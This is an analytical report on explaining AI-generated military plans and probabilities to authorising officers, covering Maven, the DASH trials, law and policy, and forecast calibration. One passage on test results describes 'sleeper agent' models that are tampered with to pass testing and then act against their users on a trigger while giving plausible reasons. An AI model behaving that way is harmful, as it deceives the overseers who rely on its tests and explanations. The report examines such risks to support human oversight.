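# Explaining machine-generated battle plans and probabilities to the people who must authorise them

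## What the systems produce and what the officer decides

A military decision support system is software that gathers data and gives a human decision-maker assessments, predictions or recommendations. Current systems combine satellite images, intelligence reports, weather data and the positions of friendly units. They use these to predict what an enemy force will do, attach a probability to the prediction and recommend a plan. The authorising officer, who may be a general in a headquarters or someone much more junior at a console, must approve the plan before anyone carries it out.

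The authorising officer sees far less information than the software took in. The officer often gets a map, a ranked list of options and a percentage, sometimes with a few lines of reasons. Whether this is enough to judge a plan depends on how the software made the plan, where the percentage came from and what information was missing.

### How a staff turns a mission into a plan

Commanders rarely invent plans alone. In the US Army a staff does most of the work, following a routine called the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply both doctrine and critical thinking to a problem, and adds that it takes time and training to master. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older field manual, names seven steps:

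1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from a higher headquarters, and the staff starts collecting maps, reports and estimates.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy and the ground allow, and what nobody yet knows.
3. **Course of action development.** Planners draft several candidate plans. Each one, a course of action, states who does what, where, when and with which resources.
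4. **Course of action analysis.** Staff officers play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, which soldiers call war-gaming.
5. **Course of action comparison.** They weigh the plans against one another on criteria such as risk, speed and expected losses.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production.** The staff turns the choice into instructions for units.

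All this is slow. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) that drafting plans alone takes hours, if not days, and that a commander and staff can typically weigh only two or three. Air campaigns take longer to plan. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe the 72-hour cycle in which US air staffs choose targets, match weapons and aircraft to them and write the orders for one day's flying. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and one of the two authors watched it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Divisions also struggle to staff their planning cells, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026).

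A useful by-product of the slow method is that the people who drafted the plans are usually present when the commander chooses. The commander can ask why the staff prefers one plan, and can also hear from the officer who argued for the losing one. They can explain their reasons, the alternatives they rejected and their doubts about the intelligence because they had to work through all of these to reach a recommendation. When software delivers a finished plan in seconds, no staff officer has done that work, so the commander sees the reasons only if the designers have made the software display them.

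### What software does now

The literature has no agreed definition of an AI decision support system, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list six functions instead. Such a system takes in data of all kinds and stores it in one place. It generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its stored data with other headquarters, and exchanges data directly with older military systems so nobody has to retype it.

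The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test did not go especially well. By 2022, they report, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

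Adoption since then has been fast. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). Every combatant command had licences by early 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026), and the Coast Guard is also pursuing it (Harper, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO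 announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations.

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven has also spread beyond targeting and now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury, or about 340 a day, one every four minutes. Many officers shared the work, and staffs had presumably prepared some of the targets long before. The figures for users, staffing and tempo show how widely and quickly commanders use the system, but not how often its output was right or how closely anyone checked it.

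The software covers some of the seven planning steps more fully than others. Maven does much of the collecting and sorting that feeds mission analysis. Experimental tools draft courses of action, and some also rank or simulate them. Once a human has approved a target, the Army's version of Maven automatically sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units. A person still gives that approval and bears the legal duties attached to it, but it is now the slow step because the steps before and after it run at machine speed.

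### Four outputs and one example

Such a system gives the authorising officer four things, which are worth distinguishing because each can be wrong while the others are right.

A *predicted event* is something that will or will not happen by a certain time, such as an enemy unit reaching a particular place. A *stated probability* is the number or phrase the system attaches to that event, whatever process produced it. A *recommended action* is the course of action the system ranks first. A *data gap* is information relevant to the decision that is missing, out of date, contradictory or outside what the system was built to handle.

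Data gaps are the easiest output to omit, because the software can produce a plan without mentioning them. Such gaps are common. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to artillery units' reports of their remaining ammunition, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. In air planning, much of the target data is in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands hold different versions. Software using either source would produce a plan that looked as finished as one built on good data.

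The following case is invented, and deliberately small.

An enemy battalion is somewhere up the road from a bridge. A decision support system gives a 70% probability that the battalion will reach the bridge within 12 hours. It recommends Plan A, which sends forces to block the bridge, over Plan B, which holds them in reserve. The newest image of the road is 30 hours old. The officer must approve Plan A, choose Plan B or ask for something else.

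The system also holds an estimate of how often each plan succeeds, depending on what the enemy does:

| | Enemy comes to the bridge | Enemy does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: block the bridge | 80% | 50% |
| Plan B: hold in reserve | 30% | 75% |

The four outputs here are the battalion's arrival (the predicted event), 70% (the stated probability), Plan A (the recommended action) and the age of the image (a data gap). A display could show the officer all four, or only "Plan A" and a percentage.

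### The techniques behind the outputs

"AI" covers several different techniques, and what counts as an explanation depends on which of them produced the output. A system like the one in the bridge example could well use four: an image classifier to find vehicles in the picture of the road, a simulation to predict their movements, a planner to rank the responses, and a language model to write the summary at the top of the screen.

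An **image classifier** is a neural network that has learned from many labelled pictures. Given a new picture, it returns possible labels with a score for each, say 0.91 for "armoured vehicle". It contains no rules that a person could read. Gallitelli calls this the black-box problem, because the network turns inputs into outputs through many nonlinear steps without showing how. He also warns of overfitting, where a network matches its training examples closely and then fails on pictures that differ from them. An analyst does not get a chain of reasoning but can still see evidence about how far to trust the label, such as the picture itself, the patch of it that most affected the score, or the network's error rate on similar pictures taken in similar weather.

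A **simulation** is far easier to inspect. Programmers specify how fast units move, how well weapons hit and how each side behaves, then run the model many times while varying the elements of chance. If the enemy reaches the bridge in 700 of 1,000 runs, the simulation gives a probability of 70%. An officer can ask for the assumptions, watch a single run, or change one input and see how the result changes. But even a complete explanation of a simulation explains only the model, and the battlefield may be different. Gallitelli makes this criticism of COA-GPT, an experimental planning program from the US Army's research laboratory, which tests its plans in a simulated battle. The scoring adds ten points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key terrain, subtracts ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats, and counts casualties on both sides. The simulation gives the exact position of every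 unit. He argues that such scoring can favour a plan that kills the most enemies over one that goes round them, and that it leaves out morale, civilian harm and bad information.

**Search-based planners** work through possible combinations of units, weapons, routes and timings. They discard those that break a constraint, such as a fuel limit, and score the rest against a stated objective. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocating aircraft to missions with the delivery routing that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do by algorithm. An explanation of the result can state exactly which constraints and objective were used and by how much the winning plan beat the runner-up. It cannot include a factor that the programmers left out. A planner with no rule about cloud cover will rank a plan that depends on a camera as highly on an overcast day as on a clear one, and its explanation will describe the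 ranking accurately without mentioning the cloud.

Other systems use **language models**, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text that fits what came before. One of them, COA-GPT (Goecks, 2024), takes in excerpts of military doctrine and the commander's mission information, as text and images. It returns draft courses of action within seconds and revises them when the commander comments. Goecks tested it against a human expert and other learning algorithms in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to military use. Unlike the other techniques, a language model will write out reasons for its plan in fluent staff prose whenever someone asks, but those reasons are also generated text and may not correspond to what led the model to the plan.

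When a system feeds the output of one of these techniques into the next, the single percentage the officer sees is subject to the weaknesses of all of them. For example, a mistaken label on a vehicle is entered into the simulation as a fact.

### The DASH trials

The most detailed public figures on how machine-generated plans compare with human ones come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it held three trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Each trial gave software teams about two weeks to build a tool for one small part of command and control, taken from an Air Force model that divides the work into 52 choices. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, DASH-1 dealt with which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield, DASH-2 with which weapon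 to use, and DASH-3 with building a full course of action around it.

Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers took part in DASH-2 in July 2025. Crews of battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked first without the AI tools and then with them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based on a visit to the trial, describes 45-minute simulations in which the software responded to a tasking order with a ranked list of weapons. The software often gave reasons for its ranking, which made the battle managers more confident.

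The speed figures vary with what is being counted. Major General Robert Claude said that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said the tools made recommendations sixteen times faster and made thirty times as many. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

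Accounts of the plans' quality are less consistent. Henley reports in an Air Force article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software's accuracy was on a par with human performance. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Claude was more guarded and said that the machine's plans were not all completely viable. He explained that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The two accounts can both be true, since the humans made mistakes too. But equal error rates do not mean equal work for the person checking. A tool that was right 70% of the time and offered 300 options would offer about 90 bad ones. Ranking the options helps only when a plan's fault also lowers its rank, and a factor missing from the algorithm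 cannot affect the ranking.

To catch such an error, the user must know which sensor fails in which weather. The trial gave some reason to doubt that the user would always have this knowledge. The scenarios included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and one battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He saw this as a reason to use the software, because it suggested options he would not have thought of. But the same lack of training makes it hard for users to tell good suggestions from bad ones when they most need the software's help.

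For **DASH-3**, in September 2025, seven teams again built tools, this time to generate whole courses of action. The operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute to produce a plan, while the humans took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans.

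Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them an hour. Most knew little beyond air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators and the software all worked from about 20 pages of briefing documents and unclassified stand-ins for real performance data. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered this material, which software does not do. The company behind the 97% figure had also reworked the entire package beforehand, cleaning every spreadsheet and translating the narrative parts into a form its program could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the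 13 steps in producing a plan that units can execute.

The comparison sets the best of several tools against the typical human result, and Henley's article gives no validity figure for the other tools. "Viable" means that a plan could work, not that it is the best available, and the 97% is a share of plans rather than any one plan's chance of success. Weather, which had caused problems for the DASH-2 tools, was not fully part of the DASH-3 simulation, so human organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The trial is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat tired people at an unfamiliar task with clean data, but weak evidence about stale or contradictory data, which an officer is more likely to have. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

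In May 2026 the Air Force went further and joined tools for all three functions into one workflow, in a trial described in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still going on. A later trial that year moved to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but the Air Force's account of it, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures on how many plans were sound.

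Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the options, from a human "on the loop", who makes only some final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and put them in order. The May trial shows what the second arrangement could look like. Battle managers in the trial did not have the authority to use space or cyber weapons. Their job, in Ohlund's words, was to "package the options for the general", and he wants computers to do that work. The tools in the chain came from different companies but shared a common interface, so the screen looked the same whichever company's software had produced the plan.

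## What it takes to authorise a plan rather than sign it

To authorise a plan, an officer must be able to stop it and must decide, based on their own assessment of it, that it should go ahead. Headquarters can also involve an officer in weaker ways that look much the same from the outside. Suppose that in the bridge example the system has recommended Plan A and the blocking force is ready to leave at 14:00.

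- An officer who is only *informed* sees a message that the force is leaving. Nobody waits for a reply.
- An officer with a *veto* can stop the force, but otherwise it leaves at 14:00. A busy or absent officer therefore approves everything.
- An officer who *signs by routine* must approve before the force leaves, but would have approved a much worse plan just as readily.
- An officer who *authorises* Plan A must also approve first, and would have refused on seeing a serious enough fault.

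The log entry for a routine signature is identical to the one for an authorisation: a name, a plan and a time.

Routine signing is a central worry in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and published with its own observations. The ICRC is most concerned about software that merges several analyses into one output. People used to take part in each analysis, but with such software the only judgement left to the user may be whether to rely on the system at all.

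The reason for a refusal matters as much as the power to refuse. Suppose a machine produces 100 plans, 30 of them unsound. An officer who signs them all sends out 30 unsound plans. An officer who refuses 30 at random sends out 70, of which about 21 are unsound, so the proportion is still about 30%. An officer who can see some of the faults might refuse 15 of the unsound plans and, by mistake, seven sound ones. This officer refuses fewer plans than the one who chose at random, but only 15 of the 78 that go ahead are unsound, or 19%.

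### The argument from responsibility

One case for requiring explanations starts from the officer's responsibility. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The officer is answerable for the decision.
2. To be answerable for a decision, a person must be able to refuse it for a reason.
3. To refuse for a reason, the officer must grasp the grounds of the recommendation and its weak points.
4. The system must therefore supply those grounds and weak points.

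The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires humans to make the legal judgements about an attack, and that responsibility for those judgements "cannot be transferred to a machine or computer program". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement of the Pentagon's position that also makes the human operator and the chain of command responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

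But making someone answerable is much easier than giving them control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a failure in a complex automated system tends to land on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the blame placed on the operator protects the technology's reputation. One of the cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open but its light on the control panel went out, because the light tracked the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame afterwards fell on them.

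An officer who approves Plan A from a screen with "70%" on it and no date for the image is in a similar position. If the battalion takes another road and the blocking force is lost, the log will show that a human approved the plan. An institution can make officers answerable just by writing a name on a form, so the argument has to require that they be *fairly* answerable. The next step then looks more plausible, because it seems unfair to blame someone for a fault that nobody in their position could have seen.

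Navies, however, hold a captain answerable for a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep. This seems defensible because the captain exercised control earlier, by training the watch, leaving standing orders and saying when to be woken. An officer might control planning software in the same way, by deciding in advance which kinds of plan it may produce, in what weather and with how recent data. That officer would need to understand the system's limits well but could review each plan less closely. This supports the case for less explanation, but only in situations the officer foresaw when setting the restrictions.

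Commanders also rely constantly on specialists whose work they cannot audit. A general does not check the meteorologist's model or the lawyer's reading of a treaty. If commanders had to be able to redo the work to understand the grounds for advice, nobody could command a unit much larger than a platoon. But a general can question specialists, just as he or she can question the staff officers who drafted a plan, and specialists risk their careers if they are careless. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, thinks a planning staff's mix of expertise provides built-in checks and balances, but considers it almost impossible to understand how an AI tool reached a decision.

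The comparison with specialists therefore lowers the standard without removing it. The officer needs to know what the recommendation is based on, what would change it, and how often the source has been right about similar questions, but does not need to follow the computation.

The *system* has to supply all this only if the officer can't get it elsewhere, and sometimes the officer can. An intelligence analyst could point out that the image is 30 hours old, and a drone could take a new one. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source. But headquarters buy this software partly to do the work with fewer people, and only the system can supply some of the relevant facts, such as which reports it discarded or how narrowly Plan A beat Plan B.

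### Testing instead of explaining

Another objection accepts the argument about responsibility but denies that explanation is the best way to meet it. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them and failed in trials. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation, and that insisting on explicable tools can harm patients if the opaque ones are more accurate. But he says doctors should use an opaque system only for the specific tasks on which it has been validated.

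A planner that can explain itself may produce fewer sound plans. Suppose an opaque planner produces sound plans 85% of the time and an explicable one 70% of the time, and that the officer can't spot any of the opaque planner's bad plans. For 85% of the plans authorised from the explicable planner to be sound, its explanations must let the officer catch nearly three in five of its bad plans without rejecting any good ones. That would be hard for a tired person with an hour to spare. Anyone who agrees with London could also cite DASH-3, where the best tool's plans scored far higher than the humans'.

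Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, is similarly cautious in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). Many autonomous military systems contain no AI, and most of those that do use fairly simple kinds, so in Wood's view explainability is either irrelevant or trivial to provide for these systems. For the remaining opaque systems, he argues that explanations mainly help designers and maintainers, while users benefit more from learning to work with the system as a team. Wood also warns that an explanation can make a system seem more reliable than it is, and some experiments on reliance support that worry.

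Versions of both views now appear in draft American law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills introduced before the annual defence act. Five would require the people who use military AI to have some understanding of it. The exception, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, consists almost entirely of prohibitions. It would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon met a standard close to London's criterion, an error rate no higher than that of a human doing similar work.

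### Where test results run out

London's argument works well for drugs because the next patient usually resembles the patients in the trial. But battlefields differ from test ranges, and from each other, in ways that affect software's accuracy. Just Security reports that in early testing Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures may not reflect how the current version performs, but they show how an average can mislead. An officer in a snowstorm who knew only the 60% figure would have trusted the label twice as much as it deserved.

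*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from satellite imagery. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may not find them in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites research which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except for those based on physics. Engineers can test a prediction of where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows well-understood laws. It is harder to test a prediction of what a battalion commander will do at a fork in the road, because the choice depends on the commander and there may never have been a comparable case.

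Unlike most diseases, an enemy also reacts. The ICRC expects adversaries to behave deceptively, in ways that quickly make training data obsolete. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that has learned to prefer decisions consistent with doctrine and then meets an opponent who fights irregularly. They also describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their users when a particular trigger appears. Good test results are poor evidence against that kind of sabotage, and an explanation may not expose it either, because a sabotaged model can still give plausible reasons.

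The most persuasive reply to London, which would hold even if the tests were perfect, is that officers sometimes know things the system does not. Suppose the officer at the bridge has just heard over the radio that a strike destroyed the battalion's fuel trucks. The 70% should probably come down, unless the system has already taken the strike into account, in which case lowering the figure would count the same news twice. The officer cannot tell which is the case from an accuracy record, however good, but could tell in a few seconds from a list of the reports the system used, with their times. Without such a list, officers can hardly use their own knowledge, which is a main reason for having a human approve the plan.

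Testing is still necessary, because a tool that nobody has tested may not work, however well it is explained. The officer also needs to see test results from conditions like the present ones. On a snowy day, for example, "wrong about tanks seven times in ten in snow" is an important weakness to show. The less closely the tests match the task, the more explanation the officer should ask for. An officer can accept a vehicle label from a familiar sensor in familiar weather largely on the tool's record. A recommendation to commit a force against a particular enemy on a particular night has no comparable record, so the officer has to examine the reasons for it.

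### Explanations before, records after

Militaries keep records of decisions for investigators, lawyers and engineers, who may spend months on a single case. These readers want the full record, including the inputs, the software version, each intermediate result, what the screen displayed and when the officer approved. An authorising officer with ten minutes needs a short selection of information that could change the decision.

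A system can keep a good record and still give the officer a useless explanation. If it stored the date of the road image in a log file but left it off the screen, an investigator can establish exactly why Plan A failed, but the officer could not have used that information. The record may even make the officer's position worse, in the way that Elish describes, because it proves that the date was "in the system". Conversely, a clear briefing that nobody saved would help the officer but leave later reviewers unable to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

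Policy proposals often treat explainability and auditability as a single requirement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend preserving human-readable reasoning traces and logs so that outputs are "explainable and auditable". The logs would help an auditor, but a long trace doesn't explain the plan to an officer who has no time to read it before approving. Several of the Senate bills would require records of targeting decisions or audit mechanisms, but Just Security finds little guidance in them on what information reviewers would need to reconstruct a decision that AI had influenced. At a minimum, reviewers would need a record of what the officer's display showed. Otherwise they will judge the decision by what the system held rather than what the officer knew.

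### The rules in late 2026

The oldest relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" is usually read as practicable in the circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers these duties part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

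Article 57 bears on explanations through its duty to verify targets, though it doesn't mention software or explanations. The ICRC considers that someone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to have met this legal obligation. The article's detailed precautions apply only to attacks. Sending a force to block a bridge is not yet an attack, so at that stage only the general duty of constant care for civilians applies, and it is harder to derive a demand for particular information from that duty.

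The **ICRC's recommendations** go further, but are not binding. The ICRC recommends that users be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, which includes accounting for its uncertainties, assumptions and biases in the circumstances of use, and that they have enough time to deliberate. It notes that armed forces already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. These recommendations come closer than any of the other rules to the argument from responsibility, because they concern what the user can do with the output before acting on it.

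The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Congress already has one check, because section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

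The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the more basic complaint that it leaves out decision support systems, the software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They blame the omission on a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement because it does not itself fire anything.

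The claim seems right for planning tools but less clear-cut for targeting. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find and track potential targets and cue them to an operator. Software built into a missile battery could therefore fall under the directive when it does that job, while a program doing similar work on a headquarters server might not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Even that change would not clearly cover the software in the bridge example, which predicts a movement and ranks two plans.

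Broader principles on AI do cover machine-generated plans. One of the five the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 list includes "explainability and traceability" and requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Both principles depend heavily on what counts as "appropriate", and neither requires that the authorising officer be given reasons for a particular recommendation before approving it. A program manager could satisfy much of the Pentagon's version with good engineering documents, even if no commander read them.

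American policy was also changing in 2026. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this implied the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. On June 5 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, including compressed testing and curtailed human judgement. The 90 days ran out on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the new version.

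Congress has drafted requirements in two versions of the defence act for 2027. The Senate's version is the more demanding. It covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security, this means being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the weapon's operational context. The text would also require training in how to question and override the system's outputs. Liang adds that systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. However, a commander could understand a weapon's operational context without understanding why the software selected a particular target, and the requirement on logic is only to keep records of it.

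The House version has weaker requirements but a wider scope. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, explicitly including operational planning. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The extended directive would probably cover the bridge software. The magazine also quotes Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, who favours legislation but wants to avoid unnecessary constraints on the tools that would lead to missed opportunities. Congress had not enacted a final act by early December 2026, so neither version was law.

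A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), relies on checking rather than explanation. It would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force that involves AI. For five years, commanders would also have to verify the system's targets against a second source, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as a non-AI one. An officer could verify a target this way without understanding the software. For a question like "is this a tank?", an independent check may well be better than an explanation. It is less useful for "is Plan A better than Plan B?", because the merits of a plan can't be checked against a second photograph.

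On September 16, 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. Their concern was speed, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The witnesses offered arguments rather than measurements, but they identified a gap in most of the legislation. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard, and finds no answer in the Senate bills. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum for the time allowed, but only for autonomous lethal engagements, so it would not give more time to an officer approving Plan A, whose software fires no weapons.

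## What a machine's probability of an event means

An officer who has time to question the 70% in the bridge example should first find out what it is a probability of. The wording on the screen may not make this clear, and the figure could come from any of several processes that measure different things.

### Pinning down the event

Two honest observers could disagree about whether the forecast "The battalion will reach the bridge within 12 hours" came true. Three scout vehicles might have arrived while the main body stopped six kilometres short. It is also unclear when the 12 hours start. If they start from the time of the newest image, which is 30 hours old, the deadline passed 18 hours ago.

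A checkable prediction states what will happen, where, by when, and under which plan. For the bridge, it might read, "At least ten of the battalion's armoured vehicles will be within 500 metres of the bridge by 02:00, if our own forces stay where they are." Somebody must also be able to observe the bridge at 02:00 to check the prediction.

Researchers who test forecasters have had to define events strictly. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives every question a rule that names the source of the answer, so a question about British economic growth depends on one particular release from the Office for National Statistics. Even careful wording sometimes fails. Metaculus, a professionally curated forecasting platform, annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch, a company that builds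 AI forecasters. In wartime, an event may also be still under way when someone asks about it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asks language models 42 questions about the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran, and warns that the right answer to some of them may be "not yet" rather than "no". A deadline removes that ambiguity, although a battalion that has not arrived by 02:00 may still arrive at 03:00.

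The condition about the plan is the easiest part to leave out, but it matters because the enemy reacts. If Plan A puts troops on the bridge, the battalion may turn back when its scouts see them, or hurry to get there before they dig in. Each plan therefore has its own probability of arrival, and a display with a single 70% shows one of them or some mixture. An officer can combine that 70% with the success rates given earlier for Plans A and B only if the enemy is equally likely to come under both plans.

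Commanders tend to block the bridges they expect the enemy to attack, so software that learned from past records might give a higher probability of arrival whenever a bridge is blocked, as if the blocking attracted the enemy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same problem in elections, where a bad economy may cause one party's victory and then continue after it. He reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, found that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers now use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and count the outcomes. Commanders cannot rerun a real battle this way, so predictions of how an enemy will respond to a plan are especially hard to check.

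### Four ways to arrive at 70%

An **image classifier** typically gives each label on its list a number, then converts the numbers into shares that add up to 1. A score of 0.91 for "armoured vehicle" means that this label got 91% of the total. If the object is really a lorry under branches and the list has no label for that, the shares still add up to 1, and a wrong label may get most of the total. The score is useful for deciding which pictures an analyst should look at first. It becomes a probability only after somebody has compared scores with correct answers on similar pictures. It covers only what was on the road when the satellite passed and doesn't predict where the vehicles will go next.

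A system's confidence score can be far higher than its accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an Air Force test of an experimental target recogniser. The program had first worked with a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

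A **simulation** gives the probability of an event as the share of runs in which it happens. If that share is 70% in one batch of 1,000 runs, another batch would probably differ by a point or two. With 100,000 runs per batch, the difference would shrink to a fraction of a point. But every run uses the same assumptions about road speeds and enemy intentions, so extra runs only measure more precisely what those assumptions imply. A display of "70%, plus or minus 0.3" could therefore be correct for the model but far from the battalion's actual chances.

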